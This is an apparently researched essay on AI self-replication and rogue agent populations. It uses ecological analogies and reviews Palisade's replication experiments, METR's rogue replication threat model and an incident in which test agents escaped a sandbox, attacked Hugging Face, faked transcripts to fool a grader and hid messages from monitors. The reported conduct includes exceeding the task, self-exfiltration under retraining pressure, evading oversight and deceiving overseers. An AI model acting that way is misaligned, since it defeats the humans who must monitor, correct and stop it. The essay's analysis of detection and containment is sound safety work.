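The researchers ran more than a thousand experiments. The table shows results against the first target for eight of the ten models they tested. It omits GPT-5.1 and an older 35-billion-parameter Qwen, neither of which ever produced a working copy.

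| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Attempts, leaving out refusals | Working copies | Success rate | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
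| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |

The last two columns differ because Palisade left out runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring ability, and anyone who wanted to release a Qwen-based worm could train the refusals away. But if an unmodified model were spreading by itself, a copy that refused to continue would produce no further copies, just like one that failed.

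Taking control of these targets was often easier for the agents than leaving a working copy on them. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control in every attempt they did not refuse, but rarely left a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 64 percent of its attempts and left a working copy in 19 percent. Many of its runs failed when the agent handed the copying to a second agent, typically because the model ran out of room to keep track of the task or because the transfer of about 119 gigabytes of weights timed out. Most introductions of species also fail, but these attempts failed partly because the agents lacked skill, and the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months.

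Opus 4.6 has no access to its own weights, which Anthropic keeps on its servers, so the researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The agents it leaves behind therefore have Qwen's 19 percent success rate, not Opus 4.6's 81 percent. A population that began with Opus 4.6 would become much worse at spreading after one generation.

### Copies of copies

Palisade counted a run as successful once the new copy answered requests, whether or not it could make another copy. The researchers therefore also tested whether copies could reproduce. They restarted the experiment from machines on which an agent had installed Qwen3.5-122B and gave the copy a new target. Copies succeeded in 9 percent of attempts in the second generation and 6 percent in the third. Palisade's range of 6 to 19 percent for this model comes from such differences between set-ups.

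The more recent *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) asked models to write a program that would let them replicate. It counted a program only if it produced a working grandchild, or a copy of a copy. Five of nine flagship models passed, as did two of seven open-weight models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the eighteen smaller or compressed models that the researchers ran on their own hardware passed.

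In Palisade's most striking result, an AI agent copied itself across machines in four countries. The researchers rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, then started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single prompt. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next one to the Indian machine. The website on each target machine had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human stepped in until the researchers stopped it after the third copy. The copy in India was still working and could have attacked another target.

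At under an hour per copy, this is far faster than the days Anthropic estimated for TV boxes, as one would expect on datacentre processors. It is less clear how reliably the agent could do it again. If it had only one try at each jump and a 33 percent chance of success, the rate Qwen3.6-27B achieved against the first target, it would complete three jumps in a row about once in 28 attempts.

The chain also involved less planning than the sequence of machines suggests. The researchers chose the four machines, made sure that each had a suitable processor and arranged for the next target to appear under the same name every time. The agent worked out how to get in, but it never had to decide where or when to go, even though waiting until a population is large enough to absorb its losses might be the most useful plan. Palisade thinks that finding servers that are powerful, reachable and vulnerable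 would probably be the main bottleneck in the wild. Most machines on the internet lack the processor that the copy needs, much as most of the ground where a dandelion seed might land is unsuitable for it.

An experiment at the University of Toronto was closer to a search. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe releasing a worm driven by an open-weight model into an isolated network of servers, office computers and household devices with weaknesses that company networks often have. The worm looked for a way into each machine separately, and captured machines with powerful processors ran the model for those without. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The researchers describe the test as a worst case because they had not divided the network into sections, as a careful company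 would.

### Soft targets and moving ones

Security experts mostly accepted Palisade's results but doubted how far they would carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, told the Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. O'Reilly expected the outcome to look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

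Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School told Live Science that the agent was "more a worm with a planner attached". He meant to reassure readers, and the description seems right. But the comparison with blind dispersal depends on whether adding a planner to a worm makes a difference. Jeff Watkins, who had also objected to the models' large size, thought that criminals speeding up familiar attacks were a more realistic worry than a model roaming the internet.

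Palisade's researchers concede most of this. They also built a public simulator that chains copies together at the speeds and success rates they had measured, and in it Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, they call this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of targets, and they agree that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately. That is a doubling about every 53 minutes, which seems possible only if every copy is as good at hacking and copying as Opus, and the copies Opus installed in the experiment were not as good.

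They reply that these barriers won't last, because AI systems are getting better at hacking so quickly. The table supports their claim about ability, and Opus 4.6 already has several successors. But the experiment didn't test defences, since the targets had none and stayed the same throughout. Defenders have AI agents too, and Palisade treats the future balance between attackers and defenders as an open question. O'Reilly's objection therefore holds for companies that monitor their networks, but it is less reassuring about the neglected machines where Conficker survived for years.

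### Identical copies and shared flaws

The formula for blind arrivals assumes that each one succeeds or fails independently. This is roughly true of seeds from many different parents, but it is a poor approximation for copies of a single model, because they have the same weights and so tend to get stuck in the same places.

Researchers have measured this in other kinds of work. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents bet on the answers to questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 means identical, so ten such agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by one model also tend to fail on the same inputs, especially when the inputs are difficult.

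If attempts to break into a machine were as strongly correlated as those forecasts, five attempts would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and the chance of at least one success would fall from 23 percent to roughly 7 percent. Nobody has measured the correlation for break-ins, so the 7 percent is only a rough guide to how much less a uniform population could gain from making many attempts.

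Switching between models would help an AI population less than one might hope, because different models tend to make similar errors. The betting agents' errors had a correlation of 0.40 even between different models, so ten agents were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. It also found that the more accurate models had especially similar errors.

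Nearly identical organisms can spread widely until something or someone exploits a weakness they share. Water hyacinth spreads mostly by cloning itself, and it is among the most successful invaders. In the 1840s, many Irish families lived on a single variety of potato, which they grew from pieces of tuber, so the plants were nearly identical and blight ruined them together.

One patch was enough to keep Slammer out, but Guan and colleagues argue that no single patch would stop their worm, since it finds a different flaw on each machine. Copies of the same model also don't all behave alike, because a model's output is partly random. Palisade's agents moved their weights in several different ways and set up each new copy differently, and some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face although nobody had suggested it. This variation makes it harder to write a single rule that catches every copy.

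An equivalent of the single patch might still exist, but it would have to act on a flaw in the model rather than in its targets. Refusals in Palisade's experiment suggest what that could look like. Qwen3.5-122B refused in none of its 114 runs against the second target but in 327 of its 421 runs against the third set of targets. The weights were the same, and something in the situation made most of the copies stop. A defender who knew how to trigger such refusals could perhaps halt a large part of a population at once, at least until somebody retrained the model. The Toronto worm had a different shared weakness, which was that it left the same traces on every network it crossed. Monitoring software could look for those traces, though the worm's makers had deliberately given it no means of hiding.

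A population of identical agents is therefore likely to do either very well or very badly against a particular defence. This uniformity is risky for a defender protecting one network, but it helps people trying to stop the population across the whole internet, because a method that works on one copy has a good chance of working on most of the others.

### Spreading on instruction and spreading unasked

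All of the agents described so far had instructions to copy themselves or to spread. Palisade says explicitly that it tested whether agents can replicate, not whether they would try to. The AI Security Institute likewise warns that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not mean a model would attempt replication spontaneously. People who describe these experiments as AI "escaping" or "reproducing" tend to merge the claim that agents can replicate with the claim that they would try to, which needs its own evidence.

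The largest test of unprompted copying is *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The researchers put agents built on 21 models in charge of an online service running on a cluster of machines. In one scenario, requests piled up, and the agent had to restore the service to a healthy state. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. The instructions never mentioned copying. The researchers ran ten trials per model in each scenario and recorded how often the agent started more instances than the task needed.

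They concluded that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The agents' behavior was milder than that phrase suggests. Starting more instances is the normal way to handle a flood of requests, and it takes one command. The instances ran on a cluster that the agent had permission to manage, and for models such as Claude and GPT no weights moved, because the service only called the company's servers. An agent that started six instances when two were enough had misjudged how many it needed, but it had not spread beyond the cluster.

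The tendency wasn't stable within models either. Qwen2.5-72B started too many instances in every trial of the first scenario and in none of the second. Claude Sonnet 4 started too many in no trials of the first scenario and in nine out of ten of the second. For either model, a forecast based on one scenario would have been badly wrong about the other.

The researchers also forbade some agents to use the cluster's resources, then repeated the test with a warning that failure would mean shutdown. They report that the threat made one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, more willing to copy itself, but the increase was from two trials in ten to three, which could easily be chance. They also write that the Claude models stopped copying once it was forbidden, but their results show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 kept starting instances in every trial.

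The Fudan group tested something closer to an escape. They told an agent to keep its system running during an upgrade and gave it a file explaining that the old version, the agent itself, would shut down for good. The agent copied itself to another server. The researchers describe one case and give no success rate. The instruction to keep running already gave the agent a reason to copy itself, and the file mentioned self-replication as the reason for the upgrade.

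A 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, which Palisade's paper summarises, provides stronger evidence. They trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, the model copied its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, against 0.5 percent in a comparison group. So a model can copy its weights out without being told to if it is under enough pressure, though in this case researchers had created the pressure.

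As of the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate themselves, although success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. That finding is now a year old and predates several generations of models. More recently, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Attacking outsiders differs from self-replication, but both involve an agent going well beyond its assigned task. Models may also resist removal without making any copies. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reported on a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model.

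Some tests may also understate the tendency. The AI Security Institute noticed that models in RepliBench sometimes realised they were in a simulation and refused to continue. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its behaviour is little evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

The importance of the missing motive depends on how a population of agents starts. There is little evidence that an agent would leave its developer's servers unasked, and it comes mostly from staged situations. But a person who releases a worm on purpose supplies the motive in the prompt, and each copy can pass that prompt to the next, as Palisade's did on the way from Canada to India. Similarly, black wattle spread from Australia to South Africa because people planted it there for its bark.

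## Dependence on human-built hardware and power: METR's rogue replication analysis

AI agents still need human-made processors and electricity after they have spread, whereas black wattle needs no further help from people once it is growing. If people can withdraw those supplies, a population of AI agents should be easier to contain than black wattle, but the evaluation organisation METR has published a detailed argument that it might not be.

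### METR's route from escape to a hidden population

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes found no decisive barrier that would stop AI agents outside human control from building up a large population.

In METR's scenario, a capable model gets beyond its developer's control because thieves steal the weights, the developer publishes them, or the model copies itself off the developer's servers. Some copies then run as agents that no human controls. The agents earn money, spend it on processors and run more copies, which earn more money. They also spread across many small, hidden clusters of processors, so that the authorities can't eliminate the population by raiding one building.

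METR considered business email compromise as a source of income for the agents. In this fraud, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to pay the wrong account. METR estimated that agents with 5 percent of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The FBI counted about $2.9 billion in reported losses from the fraud in 2023, and 5 percent of that is $145 million. METR's estimate therefore seems to require counting losses abroad or unreported losses, but it is not wildly high.

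The population that METR treated as dangerous would run on about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or equivalent hardware. Renting an H100 cost roughly two dollars an hour in late 2024, so 10,000 would have cost about $175 million a year. A modest share of the proceeds from one kind of fraud could have covered that.

An AI agent can't sign a rental contract in its own name, but METR thought shell companies would get it past basic customer checks. Agents could also buy gaming graphics cards from shops. METR estimated that such cards made up about 10 percent of the computing power then available for inference.

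The owner of rented chips can switch them off, so the argument depends heavily on hidden clusters. METR concluded that agents that competently used known methods of staying anonymous could probably hide most of their clusters, and that shutting them all down would then be impractical. The electricity figures make this more plausible. With its share of the server and the cooling, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 10,000 in one place would draw 14 megawatts, and a power company would notice. If they were split across a hundred sites, each site would draw 140 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket uses.

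Finding no decisive barrier to this route is much weaker than finding that agents would probably take it. The 5 percent share is an assumption, and the agents would have to win it from human gangs who can use the same AI models. The agents would also need to own the chips in their hidden clusters. At about $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would have cost $300 million, or around two years of the income calculated from the FBI's figure, before paying for power or premises.

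The authors disagreed about how likely a large rogue population was, and METR gave the threat lower priority. It put more effort into AI systems that could speed up AI research, a danger that can arise inside a company without any escape. There is a good case for that ranking, because a rogue population with 10,000 chips would be competing with companies that have hundreds of times as many, and those companies would probably reach any dangerous level of ability first. The case is weaker if governments decide to slow the companies down, because a rogue population would not slow down with them.

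### What has changed since 2024

Anyone can now download a capable model, so getting one requires no theft or escape. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test of one such model, the open-weight GLM 5.3, in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. The model studied fixes that had not yet reached users, worked out the flaw behind each one, and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An agent that can break into computers has less need to earn money to pay for them.

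The weights of the strongest open-weight models still take up around a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two servers of eight. METR's 10,000 chips could therefore hold about 625 sets of weights. One set can serve many agents at once, so the population might number in the tens of thousands, but it would have at most 625 sites, and closing one would stop every agent there. Police could plausibly find and raid a few hundred sites, whereas nobody could catch tens of thousands of animals one at a time.

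That advantage may be temporary. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. If that gap holds, a population of agents could soon run models with today's abilities on ordinary gaming computers, and the number of possible sites would rise to many millions.

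Chips have also become far more plentiful. Broadcom, which supplies the AI chips known as TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A rogue population of the size METR considers dangerous would need half a percent of what Broadcom shipped that quarter. This makes such a population easier to overlook, but also less formidable compared with everything else that is running.

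### What two years of falling prices buy

The amount of AI that a given sum buys has changed even more. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

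A population with M dollars a day to spend can run M/c copies if each copy costs c dollars a day. At Epoch's rate, c falls by a factor of 13 a year, or 169 in two years. A budget that pays for 1,000 copies now would then pay for 169,000 copies of the same ability. An animal's food needs don't fall like this. A house mouse eats a few grams of food a day and will need about as much in two years, so the same food supply will still support about the same number of mice.

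Other estimates of the fall are much lower. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price of inference falls by 71 percent a year when capability and other features, such as speed, are held constant. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a fall of about 40 percent a year. The table shows how many copies a budget that pays for 1,000 today would pay for after two years at each rate.

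| Estimate | Fall in cost per year | Copies after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 169,000 |
| Roodman and Bye, for abilities that are already two years old | 4.7-fold | 22,000 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 71 percent | 12,000 |
| Zhu | 40 percent | 2,800 |

These rates differ partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye follow the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while the other two follow the price per token across the whole market. Epoch's approach seems closer to the situation of a rogue population, which would look for the cheapest adequate model. But a model that passes an exam may not be able to break into a server and install a working copy. Zhu also looked at the price of completing a task and, holding quality constant, could not establish that it had fallen, although the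 data covered too few models to test Epoch's estimate.

Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A population that needed the newest hacking skills would therefore see its costs drop fastest soon after those skills appeared, when defenders would have had the least time to prepare.

A population of AI agents would get most of these savings only by replacing its model with a newer one. When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, their prices fell by only about 7 percent a year. Half of the quality-adjusted fall in price came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models arrived that could do more for a similar price.

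The ability to switch models is an advantage over any animal, since a mouse can't exchange its body for one that eats a hundredth as much. But the newer models come from human developers. If developers stopped publishing better open-weight models, the population would have to rely on cheaper hardware and whatever improvements it could make itself. Switching is also risky for the population because the new model might refuse to continue, as Qwen3.5-122B often did in Palisade's experiment.

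Human fraudsters would get the same cheap models as the agents and compete for the same victims, so income per copy would probably fall. Defenders could run 169 times as much monitoring for the same money. Rented chips may not get cheaper, because Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A fixed budget will very likely support many more copies in two years, but those copies will be weaker relative to everyone else's models.

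### Living off people

The house mouse is a better model than black wattle for a population that needs this much from people. It lives mainly in human buildings and on human food, and it has spread to almost everywhere people have settled.

House mouse numbers have followed human habits from the start. In 2017, Lior Weissbrod and colleagues reported on mouse teeth from settlements in the Levant, some of them 15,000 years old. House mice did well when people stayed in one place for long periods, but a wild relative regained ground when people moved around more.

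A population of self-replicating AI agents can't outgrow the hardware and power that humans provide. When the last 36 inhabitants left the Scottish islands of St Kilda in August 1930, the house mice died out within a few years. The islands' field mice, which could live outdoors, are still there. AI agents are like the house mice, because they would disappear too if the electricity grid failed for good or the chip factories closed. A population that could plan ahead would therefore have a reason to keep human industry running while it depended on that industry, although a single reckless agent could still do a great deal of damage.

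Human-built hardware limits how many AI agents can run, but that limit is high and rising. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the cheaper models. A population that took a thousandth of that hardware would have about 1.9 million agents. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, so the same share will support more agents every year.

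Dependence gives people power over a population only if they can cut off its supplies without hurting themselves more than they can bear. A town could starve its house mice by keeping no food, but its inhabitants would starve too. People instead protect their food with walls, lids and traps, which limits the mice without getting rid of them. With AI agents, how much people would hurt themselves depends on which supply they cut and how precisely they can cut it.

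### Who can cut the supply, and at what cost

Containment is easiest when the agents run on one company's paid service, because the company can cancel an account within minutes and lose only one customer. No invasive species depends on a single supplier that can identify it and cut it off without affecting other species.

Even then, the company has to recognise which of its customers are agents, and the agents may be trying to look like ordinary customers. Agents whose accounts are cancelled could open new ones or move to a competitor. Only a few companies sell the most capable models, so they could plausibly warn one another and refuse the same customers. Access to open-weight models is harder to control because anyone with suitable hardware can sell it. Zhu's price data cover 86 providers of AI models, and agents refused by most of them would need only one that didn't screen its customers.

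An agent that funds itself needs ways to receive and spend money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which examines whether such agents are feasible, notes that their income must cover inference, computing power, storage and transaction fees. They could hold their money in cryptocurrency wallets, which need no proof of identity, but they would depend on companies that accept cryptocurrency. Governments could require those companies to verify their customers' identities. This would slightly inconvenience many honest customers, but it would reach agents that no model developer can switch off because they run open-weight models on rented chips.

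Barnett notes that most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and according to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States. A handful of companies and one government could therefore deny a rogue population most of the best hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* adds that the most capable models may need specialised equipment. But a population on METR's scale needs only a tiny fraction of the world's chips. Barnett warns that smuggling and ordinary sales are putting more chips where nobody tracks them, and although a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train, a cluster of a few can run it.

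Electricity is the remaining supply that hidden clusters depend on. If the authorities have a cluster's address, they can cut its power with almost no disruption to anyone else. If they know only that it is somewhere in a city, they would have to black out the whole city, including its hospitals and water pumps. Dependence on electricity therefore gives people much less control over agents they can't find. Shutting down agents on hijacked machines can also harm the people who rely on those machines, though on a smaller scale. Unplugging an infected TV box does little harm, but shutting down a hospital's servers might do more harm than the agents on them.

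The most drastic option is to cut off everyone. Barnett describes a report from the research institute RAND that considers attempts to shut down the global internet and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Even these measures might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses. They would also destroy much of what they were supposed to protect. METR's conclusion that shutting down hidden clusters would be impractical makes most sense if it means that people would still have the physical means to do it, but hardly any government would be willing to use them.

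Cutting off hardware and power is also likely to cause more disruption over time. Barnett argues that as businesses, armies and private citizens come to rely on AI, restrictions on it will become more disruptive and attract more opposition. He is writing about limits on AI development, but shutting down running systems would do harm sooner. If a country had switched off every large AI cluster for a week in 2020, few people would have noticed, whereas now some companies could hardly work.

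### When dependence would end

House mice can survive without people. On Gough Island in the remote South Atlantic, where the only human presence is a small weather station, they find their own food, including live seabird chicks. They can do this because mice can breed on almost any food. An AI agent can use stolen money or computers to run more agents, but it can't make processors from raw materials and sunlight.

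AI agents would stop depending on humans for hardware and power when they, together with machines they controlled, could replace every part of both before it wore out. Electricity is much easier to produce than chips, since a few hundred kilowatts of solar panels with batteries could run a small cluster for years. Barnett points out that a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, using lithography machines (which print the circuits) and memory from a handful of suppliers, and that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A self-sufficient population would need that whole industry, along with the mines, chemical plants and robots that supply and repair it.

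Agents could get some of the hardware they need by paying people for it. Workers at a factory that sells chips to a shell company wouldn't know that the customer is an AI agent, so they would have no reason to refuse. The need for human labour therefore protects people only if the workers know they are supplying an AI agent and are able to stop. If companies automate chip production for ordinary commercial reasons, fewer people will be able to refuse, and agents that seized an automated factory would not have to build their own.

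A rogue population would not die out quickly even if its chip supply were completely cut off. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, half would still be working after six and a half years. Over that time, more efficient models could make up for the losses many times over, provided somebody was still publishing them. Controlling the chip factories could keep a rogue population from growing indefinitely, but it would be far too slow to stop one already doing harm.

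## Concealment: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

People can cancel an agent's account or cut its power only once they know where it is. Ecologists also have to find the last few animals or plants of an invasion, and they have good methods for doing so and for deciding when none are left. Those methods assume the invader isn't working against the search, which may not be true of an AI agent.

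### How ecologists decide that an invader is gone

A survey can miss rats that are there, so managers repeat it. They use a method whose chance of detecting an animal they have measured, for example by checking how many radio-collared animals their cameras pick up. Managers then know how much each empty survey lowers the probability that rats remain.

Suppose that after a poisoning campaign the managers think it equally likely that some rats survived and that none did. If rats are present, each survey has a 30 percent chance of finding them, so a surviving population would escape ten surveys in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent. If no rats are left, all ten surveys are certain to be empty. By Bayes' rule, the chance that rats are still there after ten empty surveys is

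0.5 × 0.028 / (0.5 × 0.028 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.7 percent.

Three more empty surveys would bring it below 1 percent.

Now suppose that one time in ten, the cameras cannot detect a surviving population at all, perhaps because it lives in a cave where nobody puts a camera. The chance of ten empty surveys despite survivors rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.028, or 12.5 percent, and the chance that rats remain is 11 percent. Even cameras that never missed a detectable population would lower that second figure only to 0.1/1.1, or 9.1 percent, so the managers need a different method to reduce it further.

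Invasive animals may be camouflaged, and some rats learn to avoid traps, but no animal can learn the survey schedule and hide on those days. An agent inside a company's network might read the security team's email and stay inactive during searches. The last row of the table covers a case where this cuts the chance of detection from 30 to 5 percent.

| If a population survives | Chance it is still there after 10 empty surveys | After 30 |
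|---|---|---|
| Each survey has a 30 percent chance of finding it | 2.7% | 0.002% |
| The same, but one time in ten it is invisible to the method | 11% | 9.1% |
| It reacts to the surveys, and each has a 5 percent chance of finding it | 37% | 18% |

Managers who didn't know about the reaction would still calculate 2.7 percent when the right answer was 37 percent. A hidden population is therefore most dangerous when searchers misjudge how well they can search.

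### What the agents did

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information.

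The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's testing, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

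On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages in an internal service from which all the agents downloaded software. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched eventually joined, and they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of these 1,200 agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

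The agents shared discoveries and stolen passwords, and a few assigned tasks to the others. They developed signals to ask others to wait or to veto a plan, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Agents with little time left sometimes gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that could help only the others.

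The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored. A previously unknown flaw in the software service had given them access to the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed by mistake. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that they went from a foothold on one system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. On the way, they took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and stored files in somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised.

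Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents recruited and coordinated with one another, but they weren't a self-sustaining population. OpenAI started them, and more joined the board after it launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any agent copying its weights or starting another instance of itself. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Activity on the board fell sharply afterwards. Ecologists call a population like this a sink, because it lasts only as long as new members keep arriving from elsewhere.

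### How people found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, linked several odd signals, and by 13 July the company had locked the agents out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack but that nobody yet knew which model the agents ran on.

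OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate what agents were doing inside its own systems. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on 21 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told.

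Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some earlier warning signs and failed to act on others. Agents had been leaving one another notes since 12 May, and around 26 May an internal team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the software service.

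The chance of detection in the ecologists' calculation has to include every step from the animal being present to someone recording it correctly. If a camera photographs a rat but the person checking the pictures mistakes it for a native mouse, the survey records no rat. OpenAI's tools picked up the agents more than once before the attack, but the people responsible didn't understand what they were seeing, so better hiding by the agents would have made little difference at that point.

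OpenAI rebuilt the crashed service on 6 July, which erased the message board, and restarted its tests the next day. By 8 July, agents were communicating through the service again, but they now put their messages in folder names instead of in files, as earlier agents had. Someone looking for messages in files would have found none and might have concluded that the problem was over. The agents were probably looking for any channel that still worked rather than trying to avoid detection, but the change would have misled the searcher either way.

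### What the agents hid, and from whom

Most of the agents' deception was aimed at a check that OpenAI didn't run. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the answers to their tasks, and they could simply have submitted those answers. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they believed that an automated grader would go through their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they put a great deal of work into faking the evidence.

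At least 20 percent of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. About 7 percent faked some entries, so that the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and the same transcripts showed the agents preparing them. Agents also tried to delete evidence of earlier cheating, but METR found no case where they succeeded.

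The agents often tried to get past automated security checks at both companies, but they seldom reasoned about hiding from people. In one of the clearer cases, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics. Few agents seem to have thought about the defenders. When Hugging Face locked them out, one agent decided that the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

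The agents also didn't disguise their reasoning, although the grader they feared could have read that too. OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, because these agents discussed cheating openly. It is less certain that the system would catch later agents, because it works only if agents write down what they intend, and training could favour those that don't.

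Like ecologists, METR's investigators had to estimate how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. The check resembles testing cameras against collared animals and has the same weakness, since an agent that never used the board would be missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

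There was too much material for people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied about what it found, but says that it can't rule this out and that more skilful faking would be harder to detect. This risk is like the invisible tenth in the survey calculation, because having the same model read the transcripts again would do little to reduce it. Using a different model, or records that the agents couldn't access, would help more.

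### Hiding and growing

An agent has to limit its activity to stay hidden, but a growing population of agents uses more power, network traffic and money, all of which leave traces. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded in May that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust enough to withstand serious investigation. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that such a deployment would have to avoid detection through cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, and that a single inconsistency could expose it.

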